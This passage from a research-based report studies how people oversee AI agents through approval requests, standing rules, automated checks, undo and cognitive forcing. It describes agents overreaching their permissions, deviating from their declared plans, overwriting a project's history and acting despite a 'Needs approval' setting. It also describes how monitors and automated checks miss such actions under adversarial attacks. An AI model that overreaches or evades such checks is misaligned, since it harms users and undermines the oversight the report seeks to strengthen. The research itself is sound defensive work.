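One of the two numbers measures a browser agent on everyday tasks in early 2025, and the other measures people reviewing coding commands in 2026, so multiplying them doesn't estimate the share stopped in any real product. It does show that the catch rate has more room for improvement than the agent's recall. Perfect recall would raise the share stopped only to 13.6%, whereas doubling the catch rate would raise it to 25%.

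### When asking more often is less safe

If each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, the agent's requests about trivial actions can make people miss the dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this. A reviewer has a capacity *C*, the number of requests they can answer with perfect reliability. After that, each further request lowers their reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%. After *n* requests, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

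*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who has reached request 50 is 25 requests over capacity. Their reliability has fallen by 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, so they catch half of the dangerous actions. By request 65, their reliability has fallen to the floor.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and every tenth one is dangerous. If it asks for approval every time, the reviewer is certain to catch the first two dangerous actions, but the chance of catching each later one falls to 0.9 for the third, 0.7 for the fourth and eventually 0.2 for each of the last four. On average, the reviewer catches 5.2 of the ten. Now suppose that software picks out the 25 riskiest actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the agent asks only about those. The reviewer is still fresh and catches all eight. That is about three more than before, even though the other two dangerous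 actions go ahead without review.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be difficult. Software gave each action a risk score, and the agent asked for approval of every action that scored above a threshold. Turan varied the threshold to find the safest setting.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions asked about at the safest setting | Dangerous actions missed at that setting | Dangerous actions missed when asking about everything |
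|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest setting still required approval for most actions, because Turan had labelled about two-thirds of them dangerous. In ordinary use, a far smaller share of actions would be dangerous, so the best setting would probably involve many fewer requests. Losses were high throughout, partly because the software was bad at telling dangerous actions from safe ones.

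These results all come from a simulation. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to observations of real people, and the conclusion that asking about everything is worse follows largely from that choice. The model also omits rest, although Vance and colleagues found that attention partly recovers overnight.

The model's least plausible assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action, which Turan acknowledges is optimistic. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in their sessions. If the reviewer in the invented example caught 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, asking about all 100 actions would stop about 1.1 of the ten dangerous ones, and asking about only the riskiest 25 would stop about 1.4. Making fewer requests still works slightly better, but most dangerous actions get through either way. Reducing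 the number of requests helps most if people read the remaining ones carefully.

### How far the requests themselves are to blame

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the main fault for careless approvals lies with the companies that build and deploy agents, not with users. A user has to do their own work while also judging an agent's actions, and the agent produces information faster than anyone can review it. Routine decisions encourage quick, automatic thinking, and people do not easily switch to slower thinking when an unusual request arrives. Long use of automation also erodes the skills they need to spot a problem. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to place friction at strategic points and help users regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers and train them to recognise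 fatigue.

Reports of real damage give this argument some support. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from overwritten code to leaked passwords. User review was a factor in 105 of them, which fell into two overlapping groups. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, for example by switching on a mode that approves everything, and in 31, the approval request did not give the user enough information to judge it.

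An uninformative request typically shows the command that the agent wants to run but not what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, a routine step when installing software. The line looks harmless, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains, so even an expert can't judge the request without opening the file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and commercial systems, found that most approval requests in deployed products show a raw command on a single line.

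The 80 cases of automatic approval are harder to explain. Zhong and colleagues attribute them to the burden of answering hundreds of requests in a session, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions do start with permission checks bypassed. But a public report of lost files rarely proves why its author turned the requests off, and some people would probably have done so even if there had been few of them. The collection also can't show how often review works, because people don't report the deletions they prevented.

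An experiment can separate the effect of the request's quality from the effect of the user's character. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each answered 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices that the user wanted to keep private.

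Each volunteer saw one of four designs. The simplest gave a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third added the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them, with a sentence stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time to decide |
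|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better requests cut unsafe approvals by more than half, mostly by giving people information that the short description left out. With only 20 volunteers per design, however, Hossain and colleagues could not rule out that stating the consequence made no difference. After adjustment, the design that stated it had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

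These catch rates are also higher than we should expect in practice. Even with the short description, the volunteers blocked 45% of unsafe actions, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The volunteers had nothing to do except review requests, and half of those requests were unsafe.

Poor design explains much of the problem, but information alone won't solve it. In Vance and colleagues' field experiment, students who always saw the same design were ignoring almost half of the risky warnings after three weeks, even though the warnings were clear. Anthropic described its planted commands as clearly dangerous, and most testers approved them anyway. In both cases the information was on the screen, but people had stopped looking for it. A developer who improves the wording but keeps sending hundreds of requests will probably lose much of the improvement to fatigue. Developers also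 decide how many requests to send, so Mitchell and colleagues are right to put most of the responsibility on them.

Better requests also take longer to read. At the $60 an hour used in the cost example, 33 seconds cost about 55 cents. If one action in a thousand is harmful and causes a $500 loss, blocking 75.8% of harmful actions saves about 38 cents per request, so the best design in the experiment would cost more than it saves. This comparison leaves out safe actions wrongly rejected, which rose from 8.3% with the short description to 14.2%. If one action in a hundred were harmful, the design would save $3.79 per request. A request that takes half a minute to answer makes sense only when something has already filtered out most routine actions.

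## Ways to ask people less often

A developer can cut the number of approval requests in four main ways. The user can approve a plan before the agent starts, or set rules in advance. An automated check can decide whether to allow individual actions. The developer can make actions easy to undo, so that fewer of them need approval. Each method saves the user's attention by showing them less of what the agent does.

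| Method | What still reaches the user | What no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan review | The intended steps, once, before work begins | Each action as the agent takes it |
| Standing rules | Actions under an "ask" rule | Actions that a rule allows or blocks |
| Automated action check | Mainly actions the check keeps blocking | Everything the check allows, including its mistakes |
| Undo | The result | The choice before the action happens |

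Many developers already combine these methods. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers set limits for their agents beforehand, planned with them, watched them work and reviewed the results.

### Reviewing a plan once

In plan review, the agent studies the task, lists the steps it intends to take and waits for the user to approve or correct them. Claude Code has a plan mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends for exploring a codebase before changing it.

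A user who reviews an agent's plan can spot a misunderstanding before it affects dozens of actions, each of which might look reasonable by itself. In the November 2026 study by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, 51% because it has changed more than they asked, and only 34% to stop a risky or destructive command. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, rather than only asking about individual actions later. These self-reports show how many developers gave each reason, not how much harm each kind of mistake caused, and one destructive command could do more harm than many misunderstandings.

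Sometimes a single question is enough. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a design in which an agent, before carrying out a plan, looks for choices the plan leaves open that could have serious consequences. It asks the user about them before starting any work that depends on the answers. For example, if a plan called for removing old customer records, the agent would ask how old a record must be before it is removed.

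A plan can also look sound but be wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people worked with simulated agents on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Users who could change the plan and step in during the work repaired weak plans and fixed errors. But plausible plans misled people into trusting agents that were wrong, and in some tasks the users' changes made the plan worse. Plausible plans may also mislead Claude Code users, even though they reject 39% of plans.

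Even a good plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three openly available models on web, coding and simulated household tasks. Each agent wrote a plan and then did the task without being forced to follow it. DeepSeek-V4, which followed its plans most often, carried out the planned steps in order in 25% to 45% of runs on three of the four benchmarks and in 68% on the fourth. Agents followed longer plans less often. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 followed 39% of plans with four or five steps but only 10% of those with eight to ten.

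Departing from a plan is often harmless, since an agent may find a better route as it works. The test also allowed extra actions between the planned steps, so an agent that completed its plan but deleted an unrelated folder along the way would have passed, even though a user would most want to hear about that kind of action. In Microsoft's research system Magentic-UI, users both plan with the agent and approve certain actions during the work (*Magentic-UI*, 2025).

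### Setting rules in advance

A standing rule sets in advance whether a type of action is always allowed, always requires asking the user, or is never allowed. In Claude Code, rules that forbid an action hold in every mode, including the one that skips other permission checks. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that applies standing rules to folders. A user can let an agent edit one folder freely, require it to ask before changing another, and block it from a third that holds passwords. When the agent asks for permission, the user can create a rule by denying the action and choosing not to be asked again. The agent cannot change the rules or approve its own requests.

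People often write rules that are much too broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It reported that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any command run through a programming language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data, so the second kind of rule permits almost as much as the first. It can also be unclear how much a refusal covers. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to deny a single action and to reject the whole approach.

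Rules also go out of date. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Commercial agents generally did better, but when the researchers tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in mid-2026, users could not withdraw a session's access to a folder within the app.

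### When users write the rules themselves

Standing rules seem to offer both fewer interruptions and firmer control. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, a trip to the airport and planning for the journey. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

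Yan compared three designs. The first group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model reviewed the actions in advance, allowed eight and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants in the third group began by setting a rule (go ahead, ask first or never do it) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five of the necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

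| | Approving every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules removed about 40% of the requests but also weakened protection. After adjustment for the actions and their order, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time either, because participants had to set them up, though the setup time would matter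 less over weeks of use.

The rules did so little because most of them still left participants to decide each case. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. Of the 245 cases of overreach they faced in total, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133 of them.

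It's less clear why these participants approved so much more than the others. The group with automated review answered about as many requests and was much stricter, so the number of requests can't be the reason. The strictest people in the rules group had chosen "never" and so received fewer requests, which meant that more of the answers came from lenient people. That could account for part of the 67% approval rate, but not for the weaker protection overall, since the actions blocked by "never" rules count towards the total. Late recruits, all of whom Yan put in the rules group, don't explain it either, because the gap was even wider before they joined. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already protected themselves. They reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups, but the experiment could not test this explanation.

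People were also more permissive in the moment than they had expected to be. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant in the rules group said the assistant should never do something but then set an "ask" rule that covered it. They approved the request in 24 of those cases. A "never" rule would have enforced their earlier judgement. The assistant did not need any of the private information it tried to read, so a "never" rule for that information would not have interfered with its tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose one. Participants could not have known in advance that the information was unnecessary, and a broad "never" rule on spending would have blocked the ride to the airport.

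People might be more willing to commit to narrower rules. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same person, the software could propose a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new recipients. The user should have to confirm any such rule because repeated approvals may only reflect fatigue, as Salerno and colleagues warn.

Plain-language rules also depend on software that can recognise which actions they cover. Yan built a model-based classifier to do this, and in a simulation of "never" rules it failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category. The main experiment used categories fixed by hand instead of the classifier, so a real product could perform worse than the experiment suggests.

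### Why Yan's participants did better than Anthropic's testers

Yan's participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 60% of the overreach, whereas the professional testers in Anthropic's study blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Differences in the task probably explain much of the gap. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and they read descriptions such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass". The testers were trying to get coding work done and had to spot the danger in a technical command. Overreach also made up seven of the 18 actions in Yan's simulation, so participants were often reminded to be suspicious. Each tester saw one dangerous command, sometimes after 50 or more other requests. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who also did much better than the testers, had similar advantages.

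The two studies also counted different things. An action can be overreach without being unwelcome. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have been glad of the $12 travel insurance. Leaving out the airport call, this group blocked 68% of the overreach. People have fewer innocent reasons to approve a clearly dangerous command, so the testers' attention may have been even worse by comparison than the two headline figures suggest.

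The automated reviewers also had different powers. Yan's model flagged every case of overreach, but it could only pass them to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Claude Code's check blocks the action. If Yan's model had blocked all ten actions it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user needed, including the airport ride. An automated check that can block actions therefore has to raise fewer false alarms than one that only asks the user.

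### How Claude Code's automated check works

Claude Code's check, called auto mode, sorts actions in several steps, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* set out in March 2026:

1. Actions on a safe list, such as reading and searching files, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect them later with version control, software that records changes to code.
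2. A model makes a fast yes-or-no decision about most other actions. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If this filter objects, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning at length, and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

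The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations because they might lead the model to approve a dangerous action. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest "allow" rules, such as those for any Python command, since they would let the most dangerous actions skip the check.

In tests that Anthropic published that March, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. Adding the slower review reduced this to 0.4%. Users lose very little from these errors, because the agent usually finds another way. But the slower review also let a larger share of dangerous actions through. The complete check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, compared with 6.6% for the fast filter alone.

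Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also drew the 52 from actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the check might be better or worse at catching.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user might tell an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, which the user hadn't asked for. People could make the same mistake, though the user at least knows what they meant. Anthropic said the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

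In later, more adversarial tests, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the check, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The check also improved on attacks that Apollo had held back, so it had not simply learned the examples. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of how often the check fails in everyday work.

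### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real use during May and June 2026. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check.

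This evidence is valuable because the work and the damage were real, but Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, which seriously weakens the comparison. The company had advised people to keep reviewing high-stakes work by hand, so the manual sessions may have involved more valuable systems, where a mistake would do more damage.

The study also covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. So 6.3% is the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions with manual approval. The rate among all manually approved sessions must be far lower unless flagging is very common. Flagging could also distort the comparison between the two modes. If the system flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode than in manual mode, the rate of serious harm among flagged auto mode sessions would be lower even if the check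 prevented nothing.

The experiment with professional testers, which did not depend on users choosing a mode, also favoured the check. Together, the two results make it likely that the check is safer than approval as most people practise it. Neither shows that the check is safer than a person who reads every request, and the 2.4% shows that the check still misses some serious harm.

Users should also know when a check is deciding for them. In Michael and Roesner's tests, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had set the permission for this to "Needs approval". The chatbot had inferred permission from the request. They found no way to turn this off without blocking the tool or allowing it completely.

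### Undo, checkpoints and rollback

An agent needs less supervision if its mistakes are easy to reverse. Software can save a copy of files or data before an action (a checkpoint) and return them to that state afterward (a rollback). Agents can also work in ways that are easy to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that they prefer drafts to sent messages, trial runs to real ones, and a recycle bin to permanent deletion. If OpenClaw had been able to move email to a recycle bin but not permanently delete it, Summer Yue could have restored the inbox without running to the computer.

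*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The software must have a complete record of that state. Whoever is undoing the action must be able to restore the state without anyone else's help. And the change must not have been seen, received or acted on by anyone outside.

Because of the third condition, no backup can recall a sent message or leaked data. People who read a public post still know what it said after it is deleted, and a stolen customer list remains stolen even if the company restores its own copy. The most anyone can do is limit the damage. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls such actions compensable, and gives the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and paying a fee to cancel a ticket. It counts settled financial transactions and the deletion of unique data that nobody backed up as irreversible.

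Rollback can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent edits a file and someone else then adds to it. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's mistake and the other person's work. A method that merged the two versions kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but it could not resolve overlapping edits. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also erased a row that someone had added since.

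Few of the tools that agents use have effects that can be reversed exactly. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools, of which 203 do more than read information. Their first draft listed 31 as exactly reversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample that included all 31, with help from an AI system, and put only two tools in the sample in that class. The labels are a matter of judgement, and those from the draft and the review differed about half the time, but where they differed, the review's label was usually more pessimistic.

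Always-on agents may act for weeks on false or malicious information stored in memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that reversing effects outside the system was rarer still. Most systems do not record which actions each memory led to, so someone who discovers that a memory was false has no list of actions to repair.

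Undo also helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people who checked a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers kept or audited records of what their agents did. Users who rely on undo have to inspect the results instead of making a quick decision before each action, and they may inspect no more carefully than they decided.

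### Matching approval to risk

Wu and colleagues recommend letting agents take low-risk actions freely, requiring approval for risky ones, and prohibiting some entirely. Developers seem to want this. In the survey, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code. But they don't reliably set up their agents that way. When they rated how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%, so developers who gave agents more independence in one kind of work tended to do so in the others. Wu and colleagues suggest that the products may encourage this, since many set permissions for a whole session or project. Sensible defaults for each type of action would therefore do more good than a detailed settings page that leaves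 users to match permissions to risks.

Sorting actions by risk won't always reduce the number of requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their categories to recordings of 1,209 ordinary tasks. Asking about actions that were hard to reverse or might leak data would have produced 1,904 requests, nine more than the simple rule of asking about every action that changed something. In recordings that also contained attacks, however, using the categories would have led to requests about all 29 of the harmful actions the researchers could identify, compared with 18 under the simple rule. All of the improvement came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks.

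A finer sorting method can thus improve the requests sent to users without reducing how many they get. To reduce the number as well, a developer has to let something other than the user decide the middle group, as Claude Code does by sending most shell commands to its automated check. The user can still make the decisions where a mistake would be permanent and their own knowledge matters most, such as whether to send a message to a particular person.

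## Making people think before they accept an AI's answer

An AI that only gives answers can still cause harm if people act on a wrong one. Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong and the person could have noticed. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. For some meals, a simulated AI failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. People who worked on those meals without any AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the AI's wrong suggestion, so many in the second group would have done better alone.

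The wrong suggestions came with explanations, including how much carbohydrate each replacement would cut. Designers had hoped that explanations would help people spot bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people usually form a general impression of the AI's competence instead of studying each explanation, and that an explanation can improve that impression whatever it contains.

Cognitive forcing is meant to break this habit by making people think for themselves first. It comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to catch errors in their own reasoning. AI designers have tried four main versions:

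- **Answering first:** the person gives an answer, then sees the AI's and can change their mind.
- **Waiting:** the AI's answer appears only after a delay.
- **Requesting:** the AI's answer stays hidden until the person asks for it.
- **Unlocking:** the person has to do part of the task before the AI will do the rest.

### The founding experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three versions, with a 30-second wait, on 199 people recruited online. They compared these versions with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and with no AI at all. Each person tried two designs and answered a dozen scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

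| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but when the AI gave wrong advice, they still did much worse than people with no AI. It also didn't improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing may therefore have led people to reject some good advice along with the bad, although a difference that small could be chance.

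The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives designers little reason to impose a 30-second wait when a button that reveals the answer takes a second to press.

People found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. They also rated them slightly lower for trust and liking, but those differences could be due to chance. The correlations showed a clearer conflict between ratings and results, because people resisted wrong advice best with the designs they trusted and liked least.

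Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by their "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thought. On questions the AI got wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct ingredient replacements from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The gains were much closer on the easier task of picking the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. Cognitive forcing may widen the gap between the groups mainly on harder tasks. People high in need for cognition also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, even though they gained more from them.

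### What people are asked to think about

Later work suggests that the content of a forcing step matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

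People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed results than those who answered the what-if question. But neither group differed reliably from the people who just clicked "Proceed", and answering both questions was no better than answering one. Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking users would probably pick the less effective one.

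Even the advantage of looking for assumptions is uncertain. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, the order of the groups reversed, and the group that looked for assumptions was the least accurate. The adjusted analysis also reversed the difference between tasks with and without mistakes, which suggests it may have counted wrong answers as right. If so, the adjusted result would favour looking for assumptions over no friction.

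The value of thinking first also depends on how much time people have. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a chatbot improved critical thinking when people were short of time but could harm it when they had enough.

### Does a slower answer make people more thoughtful?

A delay is the easiest friction to build, but people can spend the time however they like. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting each answer. About half did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the rest did advice tasks, such as weighing a promotion against a new job.

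The delay had no significant effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the chatbot's text. The type of task did affect the number of prompts, which averaged 6.2 for creative work and 5.1 for advice. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, only five described using it productively, for example to plan their next question. All five had the 9-second wait.

The delay did change what people thought of the answers. They rated the chatbot's thoughtfulness at 5.8 out of 7 after 2-second waits and 6.1 after longer waits, although the same model wrote all the answers. Forty-three people took the pause as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. A delay could therefore encourage overreliance by making an ordinary answer seem carefully considered. That did not clearly happen here, since trust ratings did not differ significantly. Tan and colleagues planted no errors, so they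 couldn't test whether people who wait longer catch more mistakes.

A wait may have helped in the meal experiment but not here because people looking at a picture of a meal already had a small, definite problem to solve while they waited. Tan and colleagues' participants had just asked the chatbot a question and had less obvious work to do until it replied.

Some people use a delay well. In Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues' *Drag or Traction* (2026), six designers tried an AI tool for generating ideas, one version of which displayed its answer slowly, word by word. Four developed their own ideas while they waited. The other two only resisted the delay, and both had said beforehand that they used AI to save effort. One of these two had copied the AI's output verbatim when there was no friction, then rejected every version that added some. This suggests that the people who rely most on AI may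 be the least willing to accept friction. But the study had only six participants, who all tried the versions in the same order, so this remains a hypothesis.

A designer can also give people a reason to write more by shortening the delay for longer prompts. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, asked 29 people to write prompts for short stories. In one design, anyone whose prompt was under 150 words had to hold down the submit button for up to a minute, with shorter holds for longer prompts. The median prompt grew from 15 words to 35, and people felt more strongly that the story was theirs, but they also found the task more effortful and frustrating. Everyone used the ordinary design first, so practice may explain some of the increase. Despite the delay, 15 of the 29 held the button rather than add to their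 prompt.

In a second experiment with 30 new people, the software suggested ways to expand the prompt whenever someone stopped typing. The median prompt was 155 words with both the suggestions and the delay, but 19 with the suggestions alone. The delay alone also had a much smaller effect, which fits the view that a pause needs to come with something to think about. The extra words did not make people feel more ownership than participants in the first experiment did, however.

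### Unlocking help by starting the work

Su and colleagues tested a design that responds to what people do rather than how long they wait. They asked 398 people to write an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using four summaries of evidence. Some participants had no AI, and others had an ordinary chatbot from the start.

A third group used "Engage-to-Unlock". They began with a chatbot in a tutoring mode that would discuss the essay but not write it. The ordinary chatbot unlocked once a language model judged that their draft stated a position and gave at least one argument for it. For a fourth group, the ordinary chatbot unlocked at the times recorded for people in the third group, regardless of what the fourth group had written. Comparing these two groups helps separate the effect of doing some work from the effect of waiting.

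Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same evidence, without AI help. Half of the passages contained an error.

| | Chatbot from the start | Unlocked by work | Unlocked by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts sent | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
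| Errors found and correctly classified | 38% | 44% | 45% |

Engage-to-Unlock moved effort to the start of the session without lengthening it. People using it spent almost five more minutes writing than those with an ordinary chatbot, then almost five fewer judging the passages. They were no more accurate overall. When they found an error, they identified its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary chatbot group, but they did not correctly diagnose a significantly larger share of all errors.

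Requiring people to start the essay probably doesn't explain why they copied less text, because the group whose chatbot unlocked by time copied just as little. The delay or the tutoring mode could explain the drop instead. Engage-to-Unlock differed clearly from a timed unlock only in the faster judging and the larger number of prompts.

The timed comparison has weaknesses too. Su and colleagues recruited the timed group later rather than assigning people to it at random, and 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays without ever getting access to the ordinary chatbot, 14 of them because of a software fault. In the Engage-to-Unlock group, 98 people unlocked the ordinary chatbot, but fewer than half of them used it. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the tutoring mode, which a company could offer without locking the ordinary chatbot.

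### Adding a step only for some questions

Forcing people to think takes more time per avoided error as AI improves. In the meal experiment, the AI was wrong on one question in four, and cognitive forcing raised the share of right choices on those questions by 19 percentage points. That is about one avoided error for every 21 questions overall. With a 30-second wait on every question, people would wait about ten minutes for each error they avoided. If the AI were wrong on one question in a hundred and forcing worked equally well, they would wait more than four hours. This calculation leaves out any good advice they reject.

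Selective friction aims to reduce this drawback by adding a step only where it is likely to help. Because software can rarely detect when the AI is wrong, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, added a step where a person seemed likely to outperform the model. They asked 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on four topics, and people could click to see a language model's answer. Everyone first took a quiz with five questions per topic. For 53 of them, the software added a step on any topic where they had outscored the model. It displayed both scores, asked whether they really wanted to see the model's answer and required a second click.

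These people looked at the model's answers less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They faced the extra step mostly in mathematics (49 people) and US foreign policy (42), and less often in computer science (12). Nobody faced it in biology, because nobody had outscored the model in that subject, but they asked for fewer answers there too.

Collins and colleagues suggest that people who learned that the model was weak in one topic assumed it was weak in others. Participants lowered their estimates of its accuracy in all four topics and tended to become more confident in themselves. This spillover could do harm, because in biology people turned down help from a model that, judging by the quiz, knew at least as much as they did.

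The extra step combined a click with information about the person's score, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Akhawe and Felt's browser data suggest that an extra click does little by itself, so the scores may have mattered more. If so, a message that mentions only the current topic is likely to be misread, and designers might do better to say where the model is strong as well as weak. Five questions are also too few to measure knowledge well, so some people would have received the extra step because of lucky guesses.

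### Reliance, accuracy, learning and satisfaction

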